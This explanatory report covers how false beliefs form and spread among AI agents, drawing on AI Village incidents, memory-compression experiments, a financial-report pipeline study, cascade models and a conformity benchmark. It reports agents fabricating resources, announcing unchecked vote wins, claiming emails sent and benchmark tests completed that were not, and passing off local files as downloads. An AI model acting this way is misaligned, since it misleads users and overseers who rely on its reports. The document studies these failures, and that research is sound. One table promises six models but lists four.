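# Shared false beliefs among AI agents: how they form, spread and cause conflict

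## What a shared false belief among agents is

A shared false belief among AI agents is a false claim that several agents have picked up from one another and treat as settled. In mid-2025, an agent running OpenAI's model o3 announced a 93-person mailing list that did not exist. The other three agents on the project planned around the list, and all four spent four days trying to recover it, according to the *Season 2 Recap* by AI Digest, which ran the agents.

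*False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares shared false beliefs among agents to the Mandela effect, in which many people recall the same false memory. The comparison is only partly useful, because an agent's memory is a text file. Explaining how agents come to share an error requires knowing how text reaches them.

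### What an agent reads

An agent is a language model that runs in a loop and can use tools, send messages and keep notes while it pursues a goal. The model only turns text, and sometimes images, into more text. A program around it runs the loop and carries out the model's actions. Binksmith describes the loop for one long-running group of agents in *How the AI Village works*. The program sends the model a prompt about its situation, and the model replies by choosing an action, such as clicking, typing or messaging the group chat. A server carries out the action, takes a screenshot and sends a new prompt.

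The agent's context is everything in that prompt. In the Village, it contains the operators' instructions, the agent's memory file, recent chat messages from other agents, and the agent's latest actions and accompanying thoughts. Only the context and what the model learned in training can influence its next output. If an agent sent an email yesterday and today's context has no trace of it, then as far as the agent can tell, it never sent one.

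Agents need memory files because their context has limited room. After every 40 actions, the program prompts a Village agent to write down whatever it wants to keep. The note goes at the end of the memory file, and the agent starts a new session with the updated file in its context. When the file grows too long, the agent writes a shorter version. In later sessions, the agent therefore reads its earlier conclusions, usually without the screens and messages that led to them.

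Other agents' messages arrive in the same way. In *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Jamshidi (2026) models an agent's output as a function of the question, the model's parameters and the context. The context is what the agent's neighbours, the agents whose output it can read, produced in the previous round. Yu and colleagues give the model more inputs, namely the claim under discussion, its neighbours' last messages, its private memory and web search results, some of which are articles that other agents wrote.

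A colleague's statement that "the list has 93 names" and the output of a tool that opened the list both reach the model as text in a prompt. A chat message usually carries its sender's name, but the name does not show whether the sender checked the list. Screenshots are a partial exception because they arrive as images, but if one agent writes down what it saw in a screenshot, another agent reading that note gets only text.

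In *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations*, Lin, Ning and colleagues (2025) use "belief" in a technical sense. An agent cannot observe the true state of its environment, so it maintains a "belief state", a working picture of that environment, and updates it after each action using its memory and latest observation. Experimenters mostly rely on something easier to observe. Yu and colleagues have each agent report whether it accepts a claim, rejects it or is uncertain, and they treat reported acceptance as the sign of belief. Both uses of the term apply whether or not language models believe things as people do.

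### From one false statement to many

A hallucination is a statement that a model presents as fact without support from any information it has received, though usage varies. Lin and colleagues separate factuality hallucinations, which conflict with facts about the world, from faithfulness hallucinations, which depart from what the user supplied. For agents, they extend the term to invented or mistaken operations of any kind, including errors in perception and memory. Jamshidi counts a claim as hallucinated only if it is both unsupported and incorrect. An agent that invents an email address that happens to exist has therefore hallucinated under the first definition but not under Jamshidi's.

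Ground truth is what the environment's own records show has happened or exists, such as the contents of a shared folder or a mail server's log of sent messages. Agents' notes about the environment are not ground truth, however many of them agree. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes agents that spent a day looking for a document one of them had hallucinated. Their logs accurately recorded the search but were not evidence that the document existed.

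The seed claim is the false statement that starts a shared false belief. It may be a hallucination, an outdated note or something an attacker planted. In experiments, researchers usually plant it themselves. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Spark to Fire* that spontaneous errors occur too irregularly to measure consistently, so for one set of tests they gave the first agent a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source. Yu and colleagues instruct some agents, called "fabricators", to promote a false claim. They call the rest "honest", meaning only that these agents have no instruction to favour the claim. Researchers can learn a good deal from such designs about what happens after a seed claim appears, but much less about how often agents produce one unprompted.

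A seed claim becomes a group problem when another agent adopts it, using it as a premise for its own statements or actions. Xie and colleagues recognise two forms of adoption. The agent's output may directly entail the claim, for example by stating that the software depends on a certain library when that was the seed claim. Or the output may rely on the claim without stating it. The test for this second form is whether the agent's conclusion or action still holds up when the claim is removed or negated. For example, if the seed claim is about a nonexistent list of 93 people, an agent that writes "I'll draft the invitation for our contacts tonight" has adopted the claim without mentioning the list. If it writes "someone mentioned a list of 93 people, but I can't find one", it has only repeated the claim.

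A shared false belief exists once two or more agents have adopted a false claim and confirm it to one another. These may be only two agents out of twenty, so a separate term is useful for cases where the group as a whole has adopted the claim.

### False consensus, formally

Xie and colleagues supply a definition. Let $X_i(t)$ equal 1 if agent $i$ has adopted the false claim in round $t$, and 0 if it has not. The agent's adoption probability $s_i(t)$ is the expected value of $X_i(t)$. Averaging over all $n$ agents gives the group's coverage:

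$$S(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i(t)$$

The group has reached false consensus when $S(t)$ stays above a threshold $\tau$, between 0 and 1, for a set number of consecutive rounds. The duration requirement distinguishes persistent errors from temporary ones.

Suppose researchers run the same task 20 times with four agents. By round 3, the first agent has adopted the claim in all 20 runs, and the others in 16, 14 and 10. Their adoption probabilities are 1.0, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5, so coverage is 0.75. If false consensus requires coverage above 0.7 for three rounds in a row, the group reaches it if coverage is still above 0.7 in rounds 4 and 5. If an agent opens the folder in round 4, reports that it is empty and brings coverage down to 0.4, the group has not reached false consensus. The definition doesn't set the threshold or the number of rounds, so whoever applies it must choose both, and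 a different choice can change the verdict on the same data.

Average coverage also doesn't show whether the agents within a run agree with each other. An average of 0.5 can mean that half the agents adopt the claim in every run, or that all of them adopt it in half the runs and none in the rest. Yu and colleagues report two numbers that help to distinguish these cases: the share of honest agents that accept a claim in a given round, and the share of claims that every honest agent accepts by the end. Both numbers exclude the fabricators, whereas Xie and colleagues' coverage includes the agent that received the seed. If one agent in a group of four starts with the claim, coverage starts at 0.25 and the honest agents' acceptance rate starts at zero, so the two papers' figures can't be compared directly.

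Adoption is harder to measure than to define. To calibrate their model of how claims spread, Xie and colleagues planted a random codeword and marked an agent as infected when its output contained that exact string. This gives a clear signal, but it measures surface repetition, which their own definition of adoption excludes. In the tests with the outdated notice, they came closer to the definition by counting agents that incorporated or relied on the notice and excluding those that explicitly rejected it. They acknowledge that a yes-or-no count can still miss an agent that only partly absorbs a false premise.

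### Lies, opinions and conventions

A liar knows that the claim is false, and it is hard to establish whether an agent knows this. AI Village's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* avoids the word "lies" for its agents' self-serving falsehoods because nobody can be sure of the intent behind them. The Village had run 16 models by then, and its staff had not noticed any agent writing down an intention to lie and then lying. Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* reports a larger search, of 109,000 summaries of agents' reasoning, which found 64 cases in which an agent stated an intention to fabricate something and then did so. That is about six in ten thousand, but the true rate could be higher because the search covered only intentions that appeared in the summaries.

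A shared false belief can start with a lie. *When Truth Is Distributed* (2026), a study of groups that pool scattered pieces of evidence, found that honest agents may go on relaying a deceiver's false evidence after the deceiver has left. These agents were not lying, and catching the deceiver would not have stopped them.

Opinions are different because no record can show them to be false. Kozobarich describes Village agents who planned a worldwide scavenger hunt for humans and called one another's ideas "brilliant" and "highly creative". That praise may have been poor judgment, but it could not be checked. If an agent had added that a museum had agreed to host the hunt, that claim could have been checked against the museum's reply, or the lack of one. Yu and colleagues avoid unclear cases by having each of their 540 fabricated claims place a named thing in a category it does not belong to.

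A convention can start out untrue and become true because everyone follows it. If every agent treats one document as the official schedule, it becomes the official schedule. If the players in a game vote someone out for sabotage, that player is out, but the vote does not make the player a saboteur. One sentence can also combine a convention with a fact, as in "The mailing list we agreed to use first has 93 names." The agents can make that list the one they use first by keeping to the agreement, but agreeing that it has 93 names does not make the count correct.

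### The AI Village

Much of the evidence from outside the laboratory comes from the AI Village, which AI Digest has run every weekday since April 2025. It puts frontier models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies in a shared environment. Each agent has its own computer, internet access, an email account and access to a group chat. The staff set the agents open-ended goals that last about one to four weeks, such as raising money for charity or organising an event. Human viewers could post in the chat until the staff closed it to them in the summer of 2025. The Village began with four agents working two hours a day and had 11 agents by the end of 2025. Binksmith reported over 15 agents in June 2026, and Kozobarich, an outside observer writing in 2026, reported 27 working eight hours a day.

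Tekofsky calls the Village's events "existence proofs", as opposed to controlled measurements. Each model has only one instance with one memory, so a strange habit might come from the model or from something that instance wrote in its notes. Weaker agents also hold back stronger ones, which makes models harder to compare. Some of the written history comes from models too. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the summary in AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*, which carries a warning that it might contain inaccuracies. The Village can show that a group of agents is capable of spending days looking for a nonexistent file, but not how often groups do so or whether the same models would do it again.

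The models have also changed. According to Tekofsky, o3 regularly hallucinated resources such as a phone or a budget, while GPT-5.2, which joined late in 2025, had not done so. But better individual models have not eliminated shared false beliefs. In 2026, Yu and colleagues tested ten models with fabricators deliberately pushing fabricated claims, and acceptance of those claims reached 96.0% in the worst case. *When AIs Enable Each Other's Misperceptions*, by the blogger floomf2653, traces a confusion in the Village in August 2026 over a supposed impersonation of Claude Opus 4.5.

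A shared false belief begins with a false claim that other agents confirm without checking. The claim spreads as more agents read these confirmations. Agents may then act on it, for example by writing to contacts who do not exist or counting on a deal that nobody made. When the contacts or the deal fail to appear, the agents may look for someone to blame, and the error can lead to conflict between them. An agent that checks the record or a human who steps in can correct the belief at any stage, though the agents do not always accept the correction.

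## How a false claim starts and loses its signs of doubt

An agent working on a task often needs a detail it doesn't have, such as a username, a budget or a contact. OpenAI's o3 tended to make one up. In a 2025 test, AI Village's staff gave o3 an empty memory file and asked it to create a Twitter account. When it got stuck, it proposed an invented name and password as placeholders. When asked to build a personal website, o3 made up a person called Alex Doe to feature on it.

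A placeholder name is harmless while everyone knows it is a placeholder, but it becomes a seed claim if o3 writes it in its memory file and later loses the note that it was invented. The staff suspected this happened whenever o3 shortened its memory. When they compared how often the Village's models invented data and then forgot it was fake, o3 stood out. They published no counts, so the comparison shows that o3 did this but not how often. The operators eventually retired o3 for repeatedly spreading hallucinated information, according to Tekofsky.

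Fabricated claims from newer AI models are not necessarily easier to spot than those from older ones. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) reports that AI tools might be hallucinating less than before but still give wrong answers in polished, confident language.

### Reports of things that never happened

Agents also report work they haven't done. While running an online store, Claude Sonnet 3.7 reported that it had sent outreach emails and had landing pages on Instagram and Google. A fan pointed out that none of this had happened. Claude Opus 4 claimed to have completed more than 50 benchmark tests after doing a fraction of them. When viewers asked for the result of a vote on o3's leadership, o3 announced a win without checking the votes. Sonnet 3.7 checked them and found that 9 of the 13 were against o3.

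*Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) describes the same behaviour in controlled tests, where users made harmless requests and never encouraged deception. Agents that couldn't complete a task often guessed, simulated a result or switched to a different source, then gave a confident answer without mentioning the problem. Several models created a local file and passed it off as a download.

A fabricated file can mislead a group more than a fabricated sentence, because a colleague who checks the folder will find the file there. An agent can create such a file without meaning to deceive anyone. AI Digest recounts that when o3 told Sonnet 3.7 to look up the 93-person mailing list, Sonnet took this as an instruction to create a file and made an empty one with the list's name.

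### Another agent's experience

A seed claim can also come from a true statement. On 27 November 2025, the Village's agents were writing blogs. At 10:29 a.m., Claude Opus 4.5 told the group chat about a comment on its blog from a reader asking whether models that follow instructions are too gullible for long tasks. Twelve minutes later, Claude Sonnet 4.5 announced that it would answer this comment on its own blog, and added that it had mentioned the comment earlier, when in fact Opus 4.5 had.

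Sonnet searched the comments under all four of its posts and correctly found that the comment wasn't there, but it was searching the wrong blog. At 10:54, it told the group that the comment didn't appear to exist and called this the day's fourth "false completion", meaning that an agent sincerely believed something had happened when it hadn't.

Opus 4.5 then began to doubt its own account, which was true. It went to its blog, where the comment would be, to check whether it had really replied. The page showed a "1" next to the comment icon, but clicking the icon opened an empty reply form. Opus 4.5 concluded that it had hallucinated its reply, told the group so and posted another. It then found both replies on the page. Its next blog post still called the first reply a hallucination, then admitted that an earlier reply existed. Opus 4.5 corrected the record in the chat at about noon, after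 a reader pointed out the mistake. Meanwhile, Claude Opus 4.1 had also taken the comment for its own and written a post in response.

The Village's Claude agents were bad at telling one another apart, and their names differ only in size and version number. An agent's only record that some Claude model received a comment is a line of text. If it misreads the name in that line, it has no separate memory of the event to check the name against.

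### Whether the agents meant to deceive

Some false claims are deliberate. The Village staff searched 109,000 reasoning summaries for stated intentions to make things up, because agents had invented charity partnerships and o3 had used placeholders. Tekofsky reports that they found 64 cases, including fake web addresses and claims about actions the agents never took.

The review shows that deliberate fabrication happens, but not what share of false claims were deliberate, because the 109,000 summaries covered reasoning of every kind, much of which presumably led to no false claim. Within two weeks in 2025, the Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists, and AI Village found that most of them, so more than 150, contained errors or fabrications. Even if all 64 cases in the review came from those emails, most of the false emails would have no stated intention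 behind them.

If an agent doesn't state an intention to deceive in its reasoning, that is only weak evidence that it made an honest mistake. When one Claude agent invented engagement figures for a puzzle game, it wrote only "User growth/traction metrics to demonstrate relevance" in its reasoning. An agent could write that whether or not it knew it had no such figures.

### How a memory file loses its doubts

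An agent that has just invented a username may still have evidence of this in its context. Kozobarich observed that, within a session, Village agents often notice when something doesn't match what they thought they did and check their action logs. This becomes harder once the session ends.

The Village's memory loop removes evidence when an agent turns a session of about 40 actions into a note, and again when the agent rewrites an overlong memory file to shorten it. The staff told the agents that such rewrites were uncommon, in the kickoff message reproduced in AI Digest's *Improve your memory!* (2026). One agent found by testing that a rewrite had to be at least 7,500 characters long.

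An agent can recover some of what it has lost, but only if it first suspects that something is missing. Binksmith describes a search tool that lets an agent ask about past dates. Another model reads the full chat transcript for that period and answers the question.

This invented example shows how a doubt can disappear. An agent hears from a colleague, agent B, about a list of volunteers. It looks for the list but doesn't find it, notes this, and later shortens the note three times.

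| Version | Memory entry |
| --- | --- |
| Original | Agent B thinks a volunteer list from last year may exist. Searched the shared folder, not found yet. Ask B where it saw the list. |
| First rewrite | Volunteer list from last year may exist (B). Not found yet. |
| Second rewrite | Still need to find last year's volunteer list. |
| Third rewrite | Last year's volunteer list exists. Find it and email everyone on it. |

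The first rewrite is a fair summary, although it leaves out where the agent searched. The second is not outright false, but it implies that the list exists and only its location is unknown. The third states as fact that the list exists. By then, the agent has also lost its record of the failed search, which was its best evidence that the list might not exist.

Thinking harder about the final entry won't bring the doubt back. *Meta-Cognitive Memory Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) explains this formally. Let $s$ be the true state of the environment, $h$ the agent's full history and $m$ the memory it writes from that history. An agent that works from its memory can estimate only $P(s \mid m)$, the probability of each state given the memory, and not $P(s \mid h)$. Since the memory depends on the environment only through the history, a standard result called the data processing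 inequality applies:

$$I(s;m) \le I(s;h)$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The memory can't contain more information about the environment than the history did, and often contains less.

The loss matters most when different histories produce the same note. Suppose ten agents have "volunteer list exists" in their memory files, each about a different list. Six opened their list. The other four only heard about theirs, and only one of those four lists exists. Someone who sees only an agent's note should put the chance that its list exists at 7 in 10. Someone who also sees the agent's history can be sure the list exists if the agent opened it, and should otherwise put the chance at 1 in 4.

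An agent has to choose which details to keep before it is clear which ones will matter. As *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* (2026) points out, summaries preserve what is prominent and makes a coherent story. Later questions often depend on less prominent details, such as a negation, a date or whether a missing value means "none" or "unknown".

### How often rewriting removes a hedge

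*Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) tested two memory products, mem0 and LangMem, which use a language model to turn conversations into short stored facts. Kwon inserted a casual remark about a promotion for someone called Alice, in five wordings. Both products stored all five as a confident statement that Alice was an administrator. A third system, which stored the conversation word for word, kept the tentative phrasing.

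A true statement can cause the same problem once it is out of date. In another test, Alice had been an administrator but had since lost the role. The change came up in a separate conversation that the products never received, so both kept an unqualified statement that Alice was an administrator. An agent that handled access requests then wrongly approved 69% of them when it used mem0's record and 75% when it used LangMem's. When the change came up in the same conversation as the original statement, both products updated their records and the agent wrongly approved none.

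The wording of a claim strongly affected whether agents acted on it. When Kwon gave five models the false statement that Alice was an administrator, all five wrongly approved 81% of requests. With "Alice is probably an admin", the rate fell to zero for two Claude models and to between 24% and 40% for the other three, which were older or smaller. "Reportedly" barely helped, since four of the five models treated it exactly like a plain statement. The newer GPT-5.4 acted on hearsay only 5% of the time, but even a model this careful can't take account of a hedge that an earlier rewrite has removed.

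Kwon built these scenarios to isolate the mechanism, so they don't show how common it is in ordinary use. The type of source text seems to matter a lot. In a labelled set of stored memories, *FACTWASH* (Kwon, 2026) found a failure rate of 55% for those from conversational hearsay and 7% for those from business email.

How much a model has to compress its notes also affects whether doubts survive. In a first attempt at the experiment in *Explicit, Not Longer* (Kwon, 2026), a model had to compress a single short note and dropped nothing, because it had room for everything. Kwon then made Claude Haiku 4.5 fit eight notes into 25 words. A doubt in brackets, such as "(unconfirmed)", survived in 21% of cases. In 28%, the model stored the claim as a bare fact, and in the rest it dropped the claim. Putting the doubt in a separate labelled field raised its survival rate to 44%.

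A Village agent with at least 7,500 characters to fill is under much less pressure to cut text than in Kwon's tests, so a single rewrite probably removes fewer hedges than those tests suggest. But a memory file that lasts for months may be rewritten many times.

Agents can also ignore information that is still in their memory. Claude Opus 4.1's memory contained both a charity's rejection of its benefits tool and a colleague's claim that the charity had validated the tool, and the model repeated the claim in its emails. In May 2026, the newer Claude Opus 4.7 reported that it had sent duplicate feedback to a colleague even though its memory contained a rule meant to prevent this.

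### From a wrong number to a finished report

Claims can lose their supporting evidence when they pass between agents, much as they do when one agent rewrites its memory. Singh and Pawar (2026) studied this in *The Hallucination Snowball*, a workshop paper at the machine learning conference ICML. They used a line of four agents that produced financial reports. The researcher agent, the only one that saw the company filings, extracted figures from them. An analyst calculated changes and ratios from those figures, a writer turned the results into a report, and a reviewer checked whether the report contradicted itself.

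Singh and Pawar ran the agents on 140 questions with known answers and planted 346 errors in the researcher's output before the analyst received it. They changed dollar amounts and other large numbers by 15% to 40%, and percentages by 3 to 12 percentage points.

An example based on Boeing's cost of goods sold illustrates the four states an error passes through. The true figure is $63.1 billion, but the researcher gives $71.2 billion. The error is then in the "raw fact" state, and anyone with the filing can find it by comparing two numbers. The analyst next calculates an 8.3% increase from the wrong figure. The error is now "derived", and a checker has to work backwards through the calculation to find it. When the writer attributes the increase to supply chain disruptions, the error enters the "narrative" state. It becomes "invisible" once the reviewer has approved the report as well reasoned.

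Singh and Pawar ran two checks on each agent's output to measure how detectable the errors were. GPT-4o looked for suspicious claims without access to the filings, and a simple program compared the numbers with reference values.

| Output | GPT-4o | Number-matching program | Either check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
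| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

Detection fell most when the analyst turned raw figures into calculations, and the reviewer had little effect. In the final reports, 82 of the 346 errors (23.7%) escaped both checks. Singh and Pawar's table shows that about eight errors escaped both checks at the first stage and were detected only later, so their statement that every error was detectable at that stage is slightly too strong.

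Some of the undetected errors may have disappeared from the reports, rather than become harder to see, because the writer happened to leave out the wrong figures. In a separate run of the pipeline with Gemini 2.5 Flash and no checks, only 60.7% of the planted values were still in the final reports.

Better models find more errors but still struggle without the source. Qwen3.5-397B, the best of the five models that examined the researcher's output, caught 87.0%. All the models for which Singh and Pawar give a breakdown were better at spotting altered percentages than altered dollar amounts, since a wrong dollar amount can still be believable.

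### What the escape probabilities measure

Singh and Pawar also placed a checkpoint, or gate, at each of the three handoffs. Each gate compared the numbers with reference values and attached corrections for the next agent. The gates caught 75.4%, 51.7% and 10.7% of the errors, so the paper's escape probabilities are 24.6% between raw fact and derived, 48.3% between derived and narrative, and 89.3% between narrative and invisible.

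The paper combines these in a first-order Markov model. Such a model assumes that an error's chance of moving to the next state depends only on its current state and not on its earlier history. Two derived errors would therefore have the same chance of escaping the next gate, even if one is an absurd percentage and the other a believable dollar amount. The chance of escaping all three gates is the product of the three probabilities:

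$$0.246 \times 0.483 \times 0.893 \approx 0.106$$

The model predicts that about 85 of 346 errors escape the first gate, 41 of those also escape the second, and 37 escape all three.

This calculation works only if each probability refers to the errors that the previous gates missed, and the paper's other figures rule this out. The first gate caught 261 errors and missed 85. If the second had caught 51.7% of those 85, it would have added 44, for a total of 305, but the three gates together caught only 266 different errors. The 51.7% must therefore be a share of all 346 errors, including many that the first gate had already caught and the analyst had repeated anyway.

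The first gate caught 261 errors and missed 85. The second and third gates caught only five of those 85, so 80 (94%) got past all three gates. The Markov model predicts 43%. The actual rate is probably higher because some errors are harder to catch than others, which the model's first-order assumption rules out.

The paper's steep rise in escape probabilities also needs a correction, because the earlier gates had already removed most of the wrong numbers before the third gate. Singh and Pawar report how many planted values were present at each stage, which allows a rough estimate of the share of errors reaching each gate that were caught there.

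| Gate | Wrong values present | Caught | Share of all 346 | Share of those present |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the analyst | 335 | 261 | 75.4% | 78% |
| Before the writer | 243 | 179 | 51.7% | 74% |
| Before the reviewer | 85 | 37 | 10.7% | 44% |

On this estimate, an error's chance of getting past a gate rises from about 22% to 26% and then to 56%. Errors still become harder to catch once they are part of a narrative, but the increase is much smaller than in the paper's figures of 24.6%, 48.3% and 89.3%.

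With all three gates, 16.2% of the planted errors remained in the final reports, more than the 10.6% the model predicts. Singh and Pawar attribute the gap to reformatted numbers that the gates failed to match. With a single check after the reviewer, 58.4% remained, barely fewer than with no check. Singh and Pawar conclude that the timing of a check matters more than the method. But no agent came after that single check to act on its findings, so it had little chance of removing errors. A fairer comparison would have let an agent correct the report after it.

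In this pipeline, the analyst, writer and reviewer could not open the filings. Agents in the Village can usually open the folder or mailbox that a claim refers to, but they often accept the claim without looking.

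## Why other agents confirm a claim they have not checked

When three agents confirm another agent's claim, they add evidence only if they checked it themselves. If they just read the first message and repeated it, the group knows no more than before, even though the claim looks well supported.

### What a copied confirmation is worth

Suppose an agent thinks there is a 0.2 probability that a mailing list exists. A colleague who has looked for the list is three times as likely to confirm it if it exists as if it doesn't. To combine several confirmations, the agent can turn its probability into odds (0.2 to 0.8, or 0.25) and multiply them by 3 for each colleague who looked independently. After four such confirmations, the odds and the probability are:

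$$0.25 \times 3^4 = 20.25 \qquad \frac{20.25}{1+20.25} \approx 0.95$$

Now suppose that only the first colleague looked and the other three copied its message. They would have confirmed the list whether or not it existed, so their messages don't change the odds any further:

$$0.25 \times 3 = 0.75 \qquad \frac{0.75}{1+0.75} \approx 0.43$$

The agent reads four confirmations either way. With four independent searches behind them, the list almost certainly exists. With only one, it probably doesn't.

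Many confirmations are only partly independent of the original claim. Wittgenstein imagined a man who doubts a newspaper story and buys a second copy of the same newspaper to check it. The second copy gives him no new evidence. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) points out that a different newspaper relying on the same wire service report would add some evidence, but less than an independent source would.

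Confirmations are also weaker evidence when agents check only some of the time. Suppose a colleague who looks for the list confirms it with probability 0.9 if it exists and 0.3 if it doesn't. The first colleague always looks, but the other three look only half the time and otherwise agree. Each of those three then confirms with probability 0.95 if the list exists and 0.65 if it doesn't. Each of their confirmations multiplies the odds that the list exists by about 1.46 instead of 3, so the four confirmations together justify a probability of 0.70.

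In such a group, a denial is much stronger evidence than a confirmation, because only a colleague who looked will deny that the list exists. After three confirmations, the probability that it exists is 0.62. If the fourth colleague reports that there is no list, the probability falls to 0.19.

An agent can make these adjustments only if it knows who checked the claim, and a chat message rarely proves that. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a claimed source changed how much weight models gave a piece of evidence, even when nothing in the transcript authenticated the source. An agent that writes "I checked the folder" can therefore make a claim more convincing even if it didn't check.

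Agents also seem to respond to the number of others who agree. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026), agents on a simulated social network almost never shared a post that 2 of their 10 contacts had shared, but shared it far more often when 20 of their 100 contacts had, although the proportion was the same. Sharing a post isn't the same as believing it, but an agent that counted confirmations this way would be easy to mislead with copied confirmations.

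Counting the same evidence more than once can cause large errors. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) simulated a single piece of evidence reaching a decision-maker through multiple reports. A method that treated the reports as independent got rapidly worse as their number rose. The simulation contained no language models, so it shows the errors double counting can cause but not how often agents do it.

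### Information cascades

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed how even rational individuals can end up ignoring their own evidence, copying one another and reaching a wrong conclusion.

In their model, individuals decide one after another whether to accept or reject something, which here can be a claim that is equally likely to be true or false. Each agent has a private signal, such as the result of its own search, which is right 70% of the time. It sees earlier agents' decisions but not their signals. In this version, an agent whose evidence is evenly balanced follows its own signal.

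The first agent has only its own signal, so it follows that. The second agent also follows its own signal. If that signal agrees with the first agent's decision, the second agent has no reason to do otherwise. If the two conflict, they cancel out, and the second agent goes with its own signal. The first two decisions therefore reveal both agents' signals.

If the first two agents accepted the claim, the third agent knows of two signals in favour. Even if its own signal points the other way, the evidence is two to one, so it accepts. Because it would accept whatever its own signal, its decision gives the fourth agent no new information. The fourth agent is therefore in the same position as the third, and so is every agent after it. This is an information cascade, and it starts as soon as acceptances lead rejections by two, or the reverse. If the first two agents disagree, their signals cancel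 out and the third agent relies on its own signal, as the first did.

For each pair of agents, there is a 0.49 probability that both signals are right, a 0.09 probability that both are wrong and a 0.42 probability that they differ and the process restarts. The probability that the group ends up in a wrong cascade is therefore:

$$\frac{0.09}{0.49+0.09} = \frac{0.09}{0.58} \approx 15.5\%$$

In the 1992 paper's model, undecided individuals toss a coin, and its formula then gives a wrong cascade about 24.7% of the time. The second agent sometimes copies the first against its own signal, and the third can't tell that this happened. *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a 2021 survey by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, uses the same reasoning to show that a slightly overconfident second agent can help a group, because it always trusts its own signal and so gives everyone after it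 better information.

Adding more agents doesn't help once a cascade has started. The table compares the last agent in such a sequence with a majority vote among judges who each follow their own signal and don't see anyone else's decision.

| Number of agents | Majority vote is wrong | Last agent in the sequence is wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 21.6% | 21.6% |
| 5 | 16.3% | 18.1% |
| 11 | 7.8% | 15.7% |
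| 21 | 2.6% | 15.5% |

A group that votes and a group whose agents decide one after another have the same number of signals. The vote uses all of them, but when agents decide in turn, usually only the first few signals affect their decisions. The chance that ten agents decide in turn without starting a cascade is about 1.3%.

An agent that joins the cascade in this model knows that it can infer only two net signals in favour of the claim from its colleagues' acceptances, however many there are. Those two signals make the claim about 84% likely. An agent that mistook twenty acceptances for twenty independent signals would be almost certain that the claim was true.

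Cascades happen because agents see one another's decisions but not the evidence behind them. When everyone can also see the earlier evidence, it keeps accumulating and the group eventually settles on the truth, according to a survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues. Language-model agents should be able to share evidence easily, for example by writing "I opened the folder and it was empty" in the chat. But often they have no evidence, or don't share what they have.

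### How groups of agents differ from the model

In the cascade model, every agent searches once, but in practice many agents confirm a claim without searching at all. If only the first agent searches, its search is right 70% of the time, and everyone else follows it, the group is wrong 30% of the time. This is the same error rate as a single agent's and about twice the cascade's. If the first agent made the claim up, the group has no evidence for it.

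Checking a claim also takes effort. A Village agent might spend several of the 40 actions in a session finding a file, but agreeing takes a single message. The 2021 survey notes that people who must pay for their own information are more likely to follow others. It also shows that if the first agent's signal is even slightly more accurate than everyone else's, every later agent defers to it, so the group relies on the information of a single agent.

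Agents that do check a claim may make the same mistakes, because many of them run on the same model or on models with similar training. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. This was more common among more accurate models and among models from the same developer.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that when 30 agents running on the same model started work on a game at the same time, 18 of them named their code branch "mvp-game-loop". Two agents could invent the same file name in the same way, and each would then seem to confirm the other even though neither had copied.

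Shared errors limit what even a secret vote can achieve. Suppose each of $N$ agents is right with probability $p$, and the average correlation between any two agents being right is $\rho$. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the variance of the share of agents that are right:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar{X}) = \frac{p(1-p)}{N}\bigl(1+(N-1)\rho\bigr)$$

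For independent agents, $\rho$ is zero and the variance shrinks towards zero as the group grows, so a majority becomes more reliable if $p$ is above one half. With a correlation of 0.2, twenty agents have the same variance as about four independent ones, and a group of any size has at least the variance of five.

Agents also accept some false claims more easily because they share the same expectations. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* found that models adopted another source's error more often when it matched an answer they already considered plausible. An agent that tends to expect a mailing list is therefore less likely to notice when another agent has invented one.

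Agents may also defer more readily than the individuals in the model. Anthropic points out that most applications test agents on carrying out users' requests, which gives them little experience of sources that want to mislead them. Researchers could measure deference by giving an agent false confirmations of something it knows to be wrong.

### Giving up a correct answer

Xu, An and colleagues (2026) did this in *When Agents "Misremember" Collectively*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICLR. Their benchmark for the Mandela effect contains 4,838 multiple-choice questions from 20 existing tasks, covering history and events, common misconceptions and social reasoning, general knowledge, and specialised subjects such as identifying languages. For each question, a language model picked the most plausible wrong answer.

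The model under test first answered each question alone. It then read messages from other agents, all of which supported the wrong answer, and answered again. In "generic" groups, every agent had the same instruction to make that answer seem reasonable. In "role-based" groups, five agents divided the work:

- The first stated the wrong answer with confidence.
- The second added invented details.
- The third agreed, to suggest a majority.
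- The fourth endorsed the answer as an expert.
- The fifth expressed doubt and then let the others persuade it.

Xu and colleagues measured adoption with a "reality shift rate", the share of the questions a model answered correctly alone that it then got wrong after reading the group's messages. The rate counts any wrong answer, not only the one the group promoted. To measure persistence, they had the model write a short memory of the discussion, then answer the question in a new conversation with only that memory carried over.

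They tested 13 models, the newest of which date from 2025. All of them gave up some correct answers. The table shows six.

| Model | Generic group, at once | Generic group, from memory | Role-based group, at once |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 27% | 3% | 31% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 15% | 11% | 35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40% | 34% | 49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 53% | 49% | 64% |
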